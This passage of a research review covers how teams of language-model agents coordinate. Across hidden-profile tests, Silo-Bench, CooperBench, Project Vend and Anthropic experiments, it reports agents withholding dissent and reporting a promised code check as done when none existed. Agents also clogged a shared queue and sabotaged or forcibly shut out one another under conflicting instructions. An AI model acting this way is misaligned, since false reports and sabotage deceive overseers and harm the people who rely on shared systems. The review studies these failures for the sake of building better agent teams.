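With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.55, so the group can recover even if its dissenters keep quiet half the time. With a = 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.40, and the same group gets stuck on the wrong answer.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models by comparing what agents said in discussion with the answers they gave when told nobody would see them. On three of four benchmarks, discussion helped less the further a group's c lay above its threshold; on the fourth, the relation was unclear. Reasoning models withheld dissent less often than the other models, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful.

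Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, but they may do little for models that already give the same answers in public and in private. When the researchers made four models state their private answers every time, only GPT-4o-mini benefited, because the other three were already doing so.

### Data divided among up to 100 agents

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides much more data than the handful of sentences in a hidden profile among teams of 2 to 100 agents. Its 30 tasks range from finding the largest number in a list to sorting the whole list. Each agent gets an equal part of the data, and the team has up to 100 rounds to exchange any information. Depending on the run, agents send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files. Unlike agents in a hidden-profile test, they know from the start that none of them has enough information alone.

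In 1,620 runs, an average of 36.9% of agents submitted the right answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. The total data grew with the team, so larger teams also had harder problems. To account for this, the researchers gave all the data to a single agent. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Amount of data | Simple totals: single agent | Simple totals: team | Sorting and similar: single agent | Sorting and similar: team |
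|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents' worth | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 agents' worth | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 agents' worth | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |

Dividing the data hurt performance most on tasks where every agent's answer depended on every other agent's data. On these tasks, runs in which one agent emerged as a hub that collected everything never succeeded, while 33.3% of runs without a hub did. Liu and colleagues think the volume of data overwhelmed the hub. A round of planning before the exchange slightly raised DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on the hardest tasks, from 11.5% to 17.8%.

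Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate well but cannot combine what they receive, but their own count of failures only partly supports this. They classified about 300 runs, almost half of which failed, often in more than one way. In 112 runs, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others, in one case with data from only 28 of 100 agents. In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers, and in 86 an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Only the miscalculations are clearly failures to combine information. An agent that answers too early has failed to gather it, or to notice that some is missing.

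The miscalculations were also partly due to the test's design. Agents could exchange information, wait and submit an answer, but they had no tool for running code, so they had to do the arithmetic themselves. One submitted 619 instead of 620, an error that a short program would have avoided. The study also covered only three open models from 2025, with one run for each combination of task and set-up.

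HiddenBench and Silo-Bench make different demands on teams, which is why they seem to disagree about where teams fail. The four agents in HiddenBench can easily combine their few short facts if they think to mention them. The agents in Silo-Bench, who can number a hundred, know that they must share, but they have trouble telling when they have all the information and calculating correctly with it.

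### Teamwork without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied teams whose members could not communicate. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

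Suppose the target is 183. Ten agents that all follow the same rule make the same guess, so their total is always a multiple of ten. The closest they get is 180, which is too low, or 190, which is too high, and they swing between the two. To reach 183, they have to make different guesses, for example seven guessing 18 and three guessing 19.

A team could hit the target by luck, so Riedl looked for teamwork in the pattern of guesses. The method uses mutual information, the measure behind Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents. For any two agents, it splits what their current guesses reveal about their next guesses into four parts:

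total = what only agent 1 reveals + what only agent 2 reveals + what either reveals + what only the two together reveal.

The last part is called synergy. If two agents follow the same rule side by side, either one's guess gives as much information about their next move as both guesses do, so there is no synergy. There is synergy if their next move depends on whether one of them guessed high while the other guessed low. Both guesses together are then enough to predict the move, but one alone gives no information about it.

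Synergy can also arise by accident, such as when agents react to the same feedback at different speeds. Riedl therefore compared the real scores with scores from scrambled data. One method swapped guesses between agents within a round, which kept the total but erased any individual roles. Another kept each agent's pattern of guesses but disrupted its timing relative to the other agents. If the real scores are no higher than the scrambled ones, the apparent teamwork did not depend on which agent did what or when.

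Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules, the second added a personality for each agent, and the third also advised agents to consider what the others might guess. Synergy appeared under all three. The behaviour of several agents taken together reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups given the advice. Riedl reads this as a sign that these agents had settled into complementary roles aimed at the target, but their groups did not solve the game significantly more often.

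Across all the groups, neither synergy nor overlap between agents predicted success on its own, but the combination did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that a team needs both a common direction and different contributions. This is early evidence from one simple game, and the synergy results depend on the test used. In the main test, 18% of individual groups showed significant synergy with the advice, compared with 37% with the plain rules, while a stricter test found significant synergy only with the advice. For now, the measure is better suited to studying how a team works than to predicting whether it will succeed.

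Thinking about unseen partners can also backfire. Agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck trying to work out how a guess of 8 could be too low and 9 too high. This happened because the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once.

### Why identical agents make identical choices

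Agents that have no contact with each other can also exhaust a resource they share. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often helps an agent only while the others hold back, and when they all do it, the queue clogs up for everyone. This can happen without hostility, but agents unaware of each other can also come into open conflict when their goals clash.

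In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The agents did not need to copy one another to pick the same name. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and then picks one, usually with some randomness. Agents with the same model, instructions and history have the same probabilities. If a name has a probability of 0.6, about 18 of 30 agents will pick it even though each chooses independently. Thirty human programmers would bring different habits and experience to the choice. The agents' matching choices resemble the correlated errors discussed earlier, but they need not be errors, since the name is fine for one agent and causes trouble only when others use it too.

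In Riedl's preliminary runs, raising the setting that controls randomness from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. Numbering the agents and assigning each number a different part of the work is more dependable and requires no messages. For a queue, designers can borrow a rule from computer networks, where a device whose message collides with another waits a random time before trying again. Agents with different models and histories should also collide less often, and Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use than in its experiments.

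### A shared forum, and whom to believe on it

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but its own experiments show that a forum doesn't guarantee coordination. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to each other. A forum prevents duplication only if agents read it before choosing a project and change their plans in response.

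A forum may have been more useful in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents sharing a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But Anthropic had confined the separate agents to the core code, and about half of the forum group's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token. Still, the forum group specialised and built its own tools. The two methods complemented each other, as only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

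A false report posted to a forum can also reach many agents. Anthropic tested how agents handle false reports by having a listener make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still got about 85% of decisions right, while the Sonnet models, a smaller line from Anthropic, fell to 62%. Newer models were generally better at discounting the liar's reports.

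Agents do better on the scout test if they doubt a claim that only one agent makes, but do better on the hidden-profile test if they believe such a claim. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting in general would fix one problem and worsen the other. For example, suppose the evidence so far favours option A over option B by 3 to 1, and one agent reports a fact that points to B. If such reports from this agent are right 90% of the time, the odds shift by a factor of 9, to 3 to 1 in favour of B. If they are right only 60% of the time, the factor is 1.5, and A remains ahead by 2 to 1. How much to trust a report therefore depends on the reporting agent's record.

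Counting how many agents stated a fact is a poor substitute for such a record. Imel and colleagues gave a deciding agent every fact from a hidden-profile discussion, with or without labels showing who had stated it. When the private facts favoured the right answer and the shared facts favoured the wrong one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered correctly 72.8% of the time with the labels and 97.2% without them. It gave extra weight to facts labelled with four names, although the agents had not discovered those facts independently.

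The opposite rule, favouring facts that few agents mention, is no safer. Imel and colleagues tested it on two small models by keeping the rarest facts first when shortening the record of the discussion. The models were right 90 to 97% of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but only 18 to 40% of the time when the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private.

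Appointing a dissenter also has uneven effects. On three HiddenBench tasks, Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others. Accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Mythos 5 scored about 85% on both of Anthropic's tests, so a model can be good both at believing a lone agent and at doubting one. The hidden profile is still harder in one respect, because nobody else in the group has information that could confirm a private fact, whereas the scouts' reports overlapped and the listener could check them against each other. The others can check a private fact only if the agent also passes on its source, such as the document or log line where it found the fact.

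## Two models left to talk to each other

The simplest team that can work without people is a pair of agents. Companies are already building protocols for these pairs, so that a traveller's booking agent can negotiate directly with a hotel's sales agent. Researchers have tested pairs that had to close a deal or write a program, and pairs that had no task beyond conversation.

### A customer who talks like the hotel

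In *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce had customer agents book hotel rooms, buy cars and order industrial supplies from seller agents. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. In a fourth setting, a patient agent consulted a doctor agent. The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer, built on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, against three sellers, and these 66 configurations produced more than 2,500 conversations.

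In many of the conversations, the customer agent stopped acting like a customer. After a hotel agent confirmed a booking, the customer agent confirmed it again as if it were the hotel, adding that "we look forward to welcoming you". An agent sent to buy batteries instead wrote a proposal to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. The researchers call it echoing when an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's language, viewpoint or aims.

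GPT-4o read the completed conversations and judged whether either agent had echoed the other. Average echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70% across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations in all three sales settings, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o's rate varied from 58% when buying cars to 17% when ordering supplies. Models that reasoned before answering averaged 32.8%, and those that did not averaged 37.7%. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not change the rate.

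The judge agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 conversations, but the rates still depend on which model does the judging. On the same sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46%. The large differences between the tested models are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Models playing customers slipped out of their role more often than models playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mainly to serve people, so a model playing the customer reverts to serving. That can't be the whole explanation, because a patient is also someone to be served, yet most models echoed less in the medical setting and several didn't echo at all. The researchers think the doctor's clear authority may have helped.

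About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so a company that counted only sales would have missed the echoing. But echoing doesn't always hurt the customer. One dealer agent offered a car for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent, now talking like a salesman, said it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer accepted. The echoing rate measures how often agents lose their roles but not how much money this costs anyone.

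The first slip came at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted only about nine turns. Around turn eight, the agents are often closing the deal and exchanging confirmations, and several of the published slips are confirmations. The slips could therefore depend more on the stage of the negotiation than on its length. A test could separate the two by making the agents bargain for longer before the same closing exchange.

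Instructions helped only some models. Telling the customer agent that the hotel's revenue was not its responsibility barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the message format worked better. The researchers made each agent fill in two fields, first its role and then its message, and passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to about 9%, but they tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They left out the Gemini models, which included the one that echoed most, because these could not combine the format with tools. Comparing the 9% with the overall average of about a third therefore exaggerates the benefit.

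Another remedy failed outright. Every few turns, the program added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of the agent's last message. Agents began copying the reminder into their replies, and one did so just after talking like hotel staff. The reminder came after the slip, whereas the role field comes immediately before the message it is supposed to influence. This timing probably explains much of the difference in results.

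### Conversations that close into a loop

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between two models with no people, assigned roles or task. It used the base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, which continue a text but aren't trained as assistants. Each of the 50 conversations started from a different sentence, taken from a novel, a news article, a scientific paper or Wikipedia, or written by GPT-4o. The models took turns continuing each other's text, with 25 turns each and at most 50 tokens (a few dozen words) per turn.

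Thirty-five of the 50 conversations became repetitive. One began with how odd train stations are at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of sentences about liking to go to the local library, bank, pharmacy and so on.

To detect such loops automatically, the researchers measured how far each passage was from the one before it. Their clearest measure converts the meaning of each passage into a list of numbers, s, and calculates the cosine distance,

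D = 1 − (s₁ · s₂) / (|s₁| |s₂|),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Three other measures compared the words used, the short phrases used, and changes in how well successive passages fitted together. A conversation counted as looping once the distance had stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. The researchers chose the cutoffs to match their own reading of the transcripts, so the automatic method doesn't independently confirm the figure of 35.

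The design made loops hard to leave because each model saw only the other's latest passage. When a passage was repeated, neither model had a record of answering it before. If a repeated passage leads to another repetition with probability 0.95, a loop lasts 20 steps on average.

Modern assistants also get stuck in loops, even when they can see the whole conversation. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that were given climbing as a topic. They offered each other training plans, then refined a remark about how climbing gyms grade their routes differently, and finally sent "Grades are local" back and forth. An attractor state is a pattern like this that conversations keep ending up in, even when they start differently. GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures, while Grok tended to produce mystical word salad and endless farewells.

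The conversations end differently from one model generation to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its own models, covers 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. With Claude Opus 4.1, 32% ended in "bliss", a stream of capital letters, infinity signs and celebration. That ending disappeared from version 4.5 onwards, but 66% of conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 shrank to single emojis. Claude Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with both copies repeatedly discussing why they couldn't stop. A monitor that checks only for repeated words might miss that loop.

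### How a small habit grows

In a conversation between two models, each output becomes the other's input. Suppose one model's replies are slightly warmer than the messages it answers. The second model matches the tone, as language models tend to do, and adds some warmth of its own, so the first now has a warmer message to answer. The conversation can become extreme this way even if neither model is extreme. Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, attributes Claude's bliss to this process, in which a bias that is almost invisible in a single reply builds up when a model keeps working from its own output.

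A simple formula shows how much difference this can make. Let x be the strength of some habit in a message, and let the next message have strength

ax + b,

where a is the share of the habit that a model picks up from its partner and b is what it adds by itself. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, two copies starting from a neutral message reach 0.52 after seven messages, 0.90 after 22, and eventually 1. This is b / (1 − a), or ten times what the model adds in one reply. If a person writes every other message and doesn't share the habit, each of the model's replies stays at about 0.1. The person need not notice the habit or object to it. Changing the subject or asking about something else is enough.

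The formula also shows why a pair can seem fine in a short test. In this example, the habit is at 0.19 after two messages, so a tester who stopped there would probably find nothing unusual.

Training seems to determine a model's habits. The Alignment Forum post compared saved versions of Olmo, an open model, from successive stages of training. At one point in the stage where Olmo learned to imitate model answers, every test conversation locked into two identical messages. A later stage that taught it which answers people prefer brought back varied topics, including programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in the final stage, four of five conversations ended in meditative phrases and leaf emojis. Five conversations per version is a small sample, but the endings changed so much with training that the lack of a human partner is unlikely to be the only cause.

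### Which model moves the other

If loops came only from two copies of a model reinforcing the same habit, pairing different models should prevent them. Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* with debates on 20 controversial topics. One agent argued for a proposal and the other against it, for 20 turns. Both agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed-play. The main comparison covered seven models.

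The researchers turned every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the topic wouldn't dominate. In self-play, each model's last replies clustered in a separate region, whatever the topic. Removing the instructions to argue for or against made little difference, and neither did repeating some of the debates.

In mixed-play, the two agents ended 23.6% closer together on average than the same models did in self-play. The pairs varied widely. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

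To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from model A's self-play ending, s_A, to model B's, s_B. They then measured how far along this line A's mixed-play ending, m, had travelled:

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

A score of 0 means that A ended where it does in self-play, and 1 means that it moved all the way to its partner's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.665. However, GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the listed pairs, with GPT-4o mini, so its score is based on a single partner. The result for Haiku is better supported because all five of its partners moved toward it more than it moved toward them, although the difference was small with Qwen 3.5.

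Some of this movement may have nothing to do with the partner. Two self-play runs on the same topic also end in slightly different places. If the first run happens to end unusually far from the model's normal region, the next will probably end closer to it, and the formula counts part of that return as movement towards the partner. A model that ignored its partner would therefore score somewhat above 0.

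The models' behaviour is separate evidence that they influence each other. A judge model scored each reply for traits such as flattery and agreement. When talking to a copy of itself, Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation, compared with 0.12 for the next-highest model. Its partners picked up this habit more than any other model's partners did. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

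Ko and Geiping measured the influence but not its cause, so why one model pulls and another yields is still an open question. The formula for habits suggests one possible answer. Suppose the first model picks up half of its partner's habit (a = 0.5) and has a strong habit of its own, so it settles at 1 in self-play. The second picks up 90% of its partner's habit but has none of its own, so it settles at 0 in self-play. Together, the first settles at 0.91 and the second at 0.82. Both end up well above 0.5, the average of their self-play levels, because the second model is so responsive to the first.

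Agents whose styles became similar did not always agree. After each turn, the agents rated their own position on a five-point scale. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted towards neutral whichever side they argued, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive even when its replies had become more like its partner's. For a team that uses debate to test a decision, changes of position matter more than changes of style, because an opponent that has changed sides no longer tests the decision.

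### Pairs with a job to do

One objection to these experiments is that a company would have no good reason to run two models in a conversation without a goal. Such a conversation has no way to succeed and no natural end, so repetition may be the result to expect. Two people who had to keep talking for hours might also run out of things to say.

The evidence partly supports the objection. In the Alignment Forum post, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid frameworks, numbered versions and code. When the pair could discuss anything, it was building a decision procedure again by turn 22. When given the same instructions and climbing as the topic, it stayed on climbing in all three runs, though in exhausting technical detail. Assigning a topic can therefore keep a conversation on track when a ban alone does not. But the Salesforce agents had a topic, a goal, tools and a way to end the conversation, and many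 still failed to stay in their roles.

In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a task and let them run for much longer. They assigned one agent to suggest designs and the other to write code in C. The whole task was to "write a mathematical game of Fibonacci" (in the Fibonacci series, each number is the sum of the two before it). Each of the twelve pairings, drawn from seven open models, could run for up to 10,000 iterations.

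Four pairs had a correct program in the first iteration. Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1 lost it after 3 iterations, DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 after 21, and Llama 3.3 with a copy of itself after 69. None of these three pairs recovered it. The fourth pair, two copies of the largest DeepSeek-R1 model, kept the solution to the end. The other eight pairs never produced a correct program, so the length of the conversation did not cause their failure.

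In most of the pairs that lost the solution, the designer first moved the conversation off the task by bringing up a related topic. Its job was to suggest improvements, and it had no instruction to stop when the program worked. If every pair had stopped after its first answer, four of the twelve, rather than one, would have delivered a correct program. *What are you talking about*, a summary by Staron, one of the researchers, recommends watching the conversation for repetition and changes of topic, because the presence of code is a poor indicator of whether the agents are still working on the task.

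Even the successful pair repeated itself for 7,655 iterations, mostly exchanging instructions for compiling and running the program. Only about 3% of its turns contained code that compiled. The code from two other pairs (two copies of Llama 3.2 and two copies of Qwen3) compiled every time but never solved the task, much like ChatDev's unusable chess program.

Basu and colleagues set a limit of 4,096 tokens, which they considered enough for the full history, but it is unclear whether this was the limit on the context window. If it was, thousands of exchanges could not have fitted, and the original request may have dropped out of the context. The pairs that lasted 21 and 69 iterations might then have lost the task for that reason, rather than by talking themselves out of it. The task was also vague enough for people to disagree about what counts as correct, and the researchers ran each pair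 only twice.

### The manager and the shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested two AI agents in a real business. An agent called Claudius ran small shops in Anthropic's offices, with help from the company Andon Labs. Claudius had lost money when it worked alone, partly by giving discounts, so the researchers added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and discussed strategy in their own channel.

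Anthropic says staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been chatting all night, and had moved from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". In one message, the manager celebrated going from $0 to $527 "+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. They had a real shop and sales figures, and the manager's motto was discipline, but their conversation still drifted the way the aimless ones did. A researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* describes nearly the same progression in open-ended conversations between copies of Claude, from philosophy through spirals of gratitude to something like bliss.

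Anthropic doesn't say how many nights this happened or link it to any loss of money. Few customers were around at night, so the pair's exchanges were close to a conversation without a task, even though they took place within a business. Other loops between agents have lasted longer, including one of nine days in a separate trial.

The manager's daytime record is more informative about the pairing. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the manager, and notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. The shop's tools, instructions and models also changed during the trial, so the manager's exact contribution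 is unknown.

### Which pairs hold up, and what outside contact adds

Neither self-play nor mixed-play is reliably safer. In Gothenburg, the only pair that kept its solution was a model paired with a copy of itself, and two of the three pairs that lost theirs were mixed. In the Alignment Forum post, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour to represent mutual recognition between AIs and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet eventually pointed out that they were stuck in a pattern, and Grok agreed, but the conversation still ended in a loop of wave emojis.

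The choice of model matters more. GPT-5 kept its role far more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash against the same sellers. A clear division of work may also help. Anthropic had better results with a third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, than with the manager. It credits this partly to the third agent having a separate job. A manager that mostly discusses another agent's work has more opportunities for open-ended talk.

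The easiest way to protect a pair already at work is to give their conversation a definite end. The DeepSeek-R1 pair should have stopped after its first answer, and Claudius and its manager should have stopped when the shop had no more business for the day. Anthropic eventually stopped most of the overnight rambling with firmer instructions. To find out whether the conversation or the agents caused the decline, a tester could give the same conversation to fresh agents.

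Using another model to simulate outside contact doesn't work well. In the Alignment Forum post, one copy of Grok played a bored office worker who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Several turns later, both copies were writing in all capitals about fantasy football and video games. The simulated user had the same habits as the assistant, so it reinforced them, whereas a real person would probably have gone back to the spreadsheet.

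Checking facts made a clearer difference in Project Vend. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. However, such a check corrects only the errors that somebody expected. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and the manager were both ready to go ahead. The manager cancelled it after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius could have found the law by searching the web, but neither agent had checked whether the deal was legal.

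## Agents sharing a codebase for hours or weeks

Two agents writing software together can go wrong in many of the same ways as two agents in conversation, but a tester can run their code to see whether it works. Researchers have measured coordination this way in pairs and in teams of up to 80 agents. Companies have also let teams of agents build whole programs over days or weeks and published accounts of what kept the work going.

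### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves adding two features to the same version of a library. Each agent builds one feature and can't see the description of the other. The agents work on separate copies of the code, and they can message each other at any time and take up to 100 actions each. A program then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if both sets of tests pass.

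The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure the features were compatible. But in 77% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged, so the agents usually have something to coordinate.

For comparison, a single agent implemented both features by itself. The percentages below come from the number of tasks each model solved.

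| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Messages between agents didn't raise the success rate, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on them. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages, and Claude pairs did slightly worse with them. Messages did reduce clashes between the two agents' changes. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the changes clashed in 29% of cases, compared with 51% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between agreeing on where to edit and agreeing on what to write. In one case, two agents divided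 up the lines of a file without overlap but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code contained no such check. Communication broke down in the remaining 26%, for example when a direct question got no answer. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Zhu said he had expected models that could speak English to coordinate more closely. Their fluency often hid the failures.

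Part of the gap comes from the test's design. Neither member of a pair can see the other's copy of the code or run the merged program, whereas the single agent can test both features together. Human programmers would normally merge and test their work before finishing. CooperBench therefore measures how well agents coordinate through promises alone, which is harder than most real teamwork. Letting each pair test the merged code once before finishing would show how much of the gap remains.

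Success fell further in larger teams. On 46 tasks, it was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brings its own feature, some decline is inevitable because more features have to work. The two-agent result implies about 83% success per feature, which predicts 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were well below that, so the larger teams seem to have had extra trouble coordinating, though the experiment was small.

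*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same loss from pairing. On 47 CooperBench tasks, a single agent solved 26, and ordinary pairs running on the same model solved fewer. Pairs using the paper's system, also called Relic, solved 28. The system lets agents propose rules after repeated trouble, such as requiring a review whenever an agent changes an interface that other code depends on. Once the team adopts a rule, the software applies it to whoever holds the relevant role. The two-task difference is too small to show that Relic pairs beat a single agent, but the system did make up for the loss from pairing.

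Du and colleagues also tested whether the software has to enforce such rules or agents only need to read them. New team members passed 25.4% of checks on how the program behaved when they inherited no rules, 34.6% when they got the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software enforced the same rules. This fits the broken promises in CooperBench, since an agent can read a rule and still not follow it.

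On the full benchmark, Relic solved 79.1% of 469 tasks, after Du and colleagues excluded another 183 (more than a quarter of the original set) as broken. If those 183 tasks were impossible to solve, they lowered the original scores of both single agents and pairs, so the ratio between those scores is more trustworthy than either score.

### Up to 80 agents building a game

CooperBench assigns each agent's work in advance. Anthropic let agents divide the work themselves in a test where teams of 10 to 80 had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository.

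Anthropic tested five of its models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5) with three team structures. In the first, agents were told only to form teams and work together. In the second, they were told which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In the third, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest. The choice of structure made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players, so Anthropic compared how the teams had worked instead.

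Programmers usually add code to a shared project through pull requests, which are proposed changes that enter the main version only when somebody merges them. Anthropic measured what share of a team's pull requests had been merged by the end of the run.

It also measured code sharing, or how much an agent worked on files that others had written too. Anthropic describes the score in words, which amount to the formula

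sharing = Σ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the proportion of file i that the agent wrote. Suppose an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 30 lines of another. Other agents wrote 10% of the first file and 70% of the second, so its score is

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25.

An agent that edits only its own files scores 0, and one that makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. The team's score is the median of its agents' scores.

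In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but left most of their pull requests (876 and 980, respectively) unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent shared almost none of its files with other agents.

Keeping to one's own files raises the merge rate by avoiding conflicts, and this matters more as the team grows. Suppose each agent is editing one of a project's 50 files, chosen at random. In a team of n agents, the chance that nobody else is editing the same file as a given agent is 0.98ⁿ⁻¹, which is 83% with 10 agents and 20% with 80. Conflicts therefore become more common in larger teams even if no agent behaves any differently. If every agent has its own file, the chance is 100% at any team size. A team can therefore get a high merge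 rate without coordinating at all. Two agents could each write a combat system in a separate file and merge both without a conflict, leaving the game with two combat systems that don't work together.

Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively high sharing score. Its agents changed the same files and still got their work accepted, which is better evidence of coordination than either measure alone. But sharing was low for every model in absolute terms, and Sonnet 5's games were no good either. The sharing score also can't distinguish an agent that improves another agent's code from one that needlessly rewrites it. Both measures describe how a team works, so testers also need to check whether the product does what it should.

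### Three agents with contradictory instructions

The agents building the game shared a goal. In another Anthropic test, based on behaviour the company had seen in real use, the agents had goals they couldn't all achieve. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program on a shared machine from Python to a different language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

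Whichever model they ran on, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one stopped taking part; truce, where all three agreed on a resolution; and conflicts that were never settled.

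With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

An episode is labelled a truce based only on how it ended, so the label covers both three agents that talk as soon as they notice one another and three that disrupt a shared system for two hours before apologising. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent had already won by force and then reversed its actions. If the program had been serving customers, the truce wouldn't have undone the outage. Anthropic observes that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

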